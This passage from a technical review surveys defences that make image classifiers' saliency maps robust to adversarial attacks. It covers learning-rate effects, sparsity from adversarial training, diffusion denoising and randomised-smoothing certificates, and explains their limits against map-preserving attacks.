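Neither group reports what a joint attack does to a classifier trained this way. The prediction and the map were attacked in separate tests, each with its own perturbations. A classifier with 28% accuracy on attacked images still misclassifies the other 72%. If its maps also resist change, some of those errors may come with a map close to the benign one, which is what a map-preserving attacker wants.

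### Why the two kinds of training are compatible

AID pushes the maps of clean and attacked images apart, while the classifier training pulls them together. Both fit the rule that a map should change when, and only when, the prediction does. The classifier training tries to keep the prediction correct on a perturbed image, and if it succeeds, the map should stay the same too. AID leaves the classifier unchanged and deals with images that have already fooled it, so their maps should change.

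A developer could therefore harden the classifier first and then train the explanation network on the attacks that still succeed. Many attacks would fail against a hardened classifier, but the AID loss doesn't check whether an attack worked, so it would still push the maps of the original and attacked images apart, which breaks the rule. Applying the loss only to images whose prediction changed would solve this. Neither paper tests the two defences together.

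### Steadier maps from a higher learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that training with a high learning rate can make a classifier's gradient maps steadier, even without a penalty. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network's parameters.

Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a narrow valley. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature $c$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the signed distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta c$. With $\eta = 0.03$ and $c = 100$, the factor is −2, so the steps overshoot further each time. With $c = 20$, it is 0.4 and the steps converge. A high learning rate therefore favours solutions where the loss is fairly flat.

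This flatness concerns the parameters, whereas a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two by proving, under idealised assumptions, that the maximum input curvature after training with a higher learning rate is on average no greater than with a lower one, up to constant factors. When this curvature is lower, small changes to the image change the gradient, and so the map, less.

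On Imagenette, the sensitivity of ResNet-50's gradient map fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. For the transformer ViT-B/16, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. A direct penalty on the input gradients gave similar results, but training took about four times as long. All these networks were trained from scratch on ten classes, so the benefit for large pretrained classifiers is unknown.

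The gain often does not extend to maps made from attention weights. Softmax makes each token's weights add up to 1, and a higher learning rate lets them concentrate on fewer patches. An attack can change a concentrated map more than one in which every patch must keep nearly equal weight, because it can shift the concentrated weight from one patch to another. Replacing softmax with a version that has no fixed total restored the benefit in some cases, but existing pretrained weights could no longer be used.

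The sensitivity test mainly covers attacks on the explanation alone. A steadier gradient map would make a new map harder to forge, but it might make the old one easier to preserve while changing the prediction. Nobody has yet tested this defence with a joint attack.

### Sparse maps after adversarial training

As a side effect, adversarial training makes gradient maps sparse, with most pixels near zero and the rest often tracing the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026) gives a mathematical account of this.

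Training against attacks that can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount favours gradients whose absolute values have a small sum, and this favours sparse gradients. Suppose a linear classifier needs weights $(w_1, w_2)$ with $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$ to separate two classes. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ satisfy this, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.2 respectively, so the training favours the first option, which puts all the weight on one pixel. A penalty on Euclidean size would favour the second, at 0.89 compared with 1.

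The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the network and the dataset grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier $f$ that also minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term averages the gradient sum over the data distribution $\mu$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, measures the classifier's complexity. The proof uses a close variant of adversarial training and doesn't extend to deep networks.

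In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, gradients were also sparser when the models were trained with larger perturbation budgets. Training against attacks with a Euclidean budget didn't make the gradients sparser by a measure that ignores their overall size, which fits the explanation well.

A sparse saliency map is easier to read, but the distance between the maps before and after an attack stays low even if all the bright pixels move. Adversarial training can therefore reduce this distance by making maps sparser, without making the explanation any more stable.

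### Removing noise before explaining

Denoised diffusion smoothing is meant to clean up an image before it reaches a vision transformer. It adds random noise, then removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones). The method repeats this with fresh noise and averages the resulting maps to produce the final one. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and offered proofs that it makes a transformer's explanations robust.

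Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results. They ran PGD at 8/255 on 4,276 ImageNet photographs and measured how well the maps matched outlines of the objects. For a map that combines gradients with relevance, denoising raised the share of correctly marked pixels from 73% to 77% on the transformer ViT and from 68% to 79% on DeiT. Attribution Rollout, a newer method, gained as much, from 74% to 78% on ViT and from 68% to 79% on DeiT. The other four maps gave mixed results. Plain rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, rose from 72% to 76% on ViT but didn't improve on DeiT, and the figure for DeiT's raw attention weights fell from 66% to 60%.

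Kurek and colleagues examined two theorems and found a counterexample to one and a gap in the proof of the other. They published corrected versions of both. The method also made some explanations more than ten times slower to compute.

As described, the classification test applies the attack first and the denoising afterwards, so the attacker apparently did not account for the denoising. The outline score can also miss attacks that preserve the saliency map. Such an attack on a picture of a dog would leave the dog highlighted and get a good score, even if the classifier now predicted a truck.

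### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a stated size, so it doesn't rely on a search for attacks. Most certificates for saliency maps use randomised smoothing, which adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and reports the most frequent or average result. A small change to the image shifts this result only slightly, because the distributions of noisy copies for the original and changed images overlap heavily.

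Early certificates gave one number for the whole map. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) puts a lower limit on how many of the most salient pixels in a smoothed gradient map stay the same. Two of its examples use the top 20% of pixels and a Euclidean change of 0.03. Changing one colour value of one pixel by about eight levels uses up that budget, whereas the ADV² budget of 0.031 allows a change of about that size in every colour value. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also certifies the map as a whole, but draws the noise from a uniform distribution.

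Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They first turn each map into a yes-or-no picture $h^K$, in which the top $K$ per cent of pixels get a 1 and the rest a 0. Then they add noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and count how often each pixel gets each value:

$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}\big(h_i^K(x+\eta) = 1\big) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}\big(h_i^K(x+\eta) = 0\big) > \tau \\ \text{no decision} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

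The threshold $\tau$ is at least one half. For every pixel with a decision, the certificate covers all changes to the image with a Euclidean size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, for example, $R$ is about 0.17.

According to the theorem as printed, the pixel's output stays the same throughout this radius, but the mathematics of smoothing supports a slightly weaker guarantee. A pixel that is in the top group in just over 75% of noisy copies could drop to just over 50% near the edge of the radius, which is below the threshold for a decision. The certificate therefore rules out a switch from "important" to "unimportant", but a pixel may still become undecided. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map, and because the probabilities come from sampling, it holds with a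 chosen level of confidence.

A radius of 0.17 is much smaller than the ADV² budget, which allows changes of Euclidean size up to 12.0. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of size 0.17 spread evenly over an image alters each value by about 0.0004, or a tenth of a brightness level. Covering the full ADV² budget at the same threshold would take noise with a standard deviation of about 18 on that scale, which would completely obscure the picture.

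Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers. For each method, they measured the share of pixels they could certify, whether the certified pixels fell on the right object, and whether removing those pixels lowered the classifier's confidence. LRP and RISE, which averages the effect of many random masks, gave the best balance of the three.

A map certificate protects against an attacker who wants to forge a new map, as long as the change to the image stays within the certified radius. It does not protect against a map-preserving attack, which changes the class while keeping the map the same, because it does not cover the prediction. Randomised smoothing can also certify the predicted class. With both certificates, no change within the smaller of the two radii can flip the smoothed prediction or switch a certified pixel between important and unimportant.
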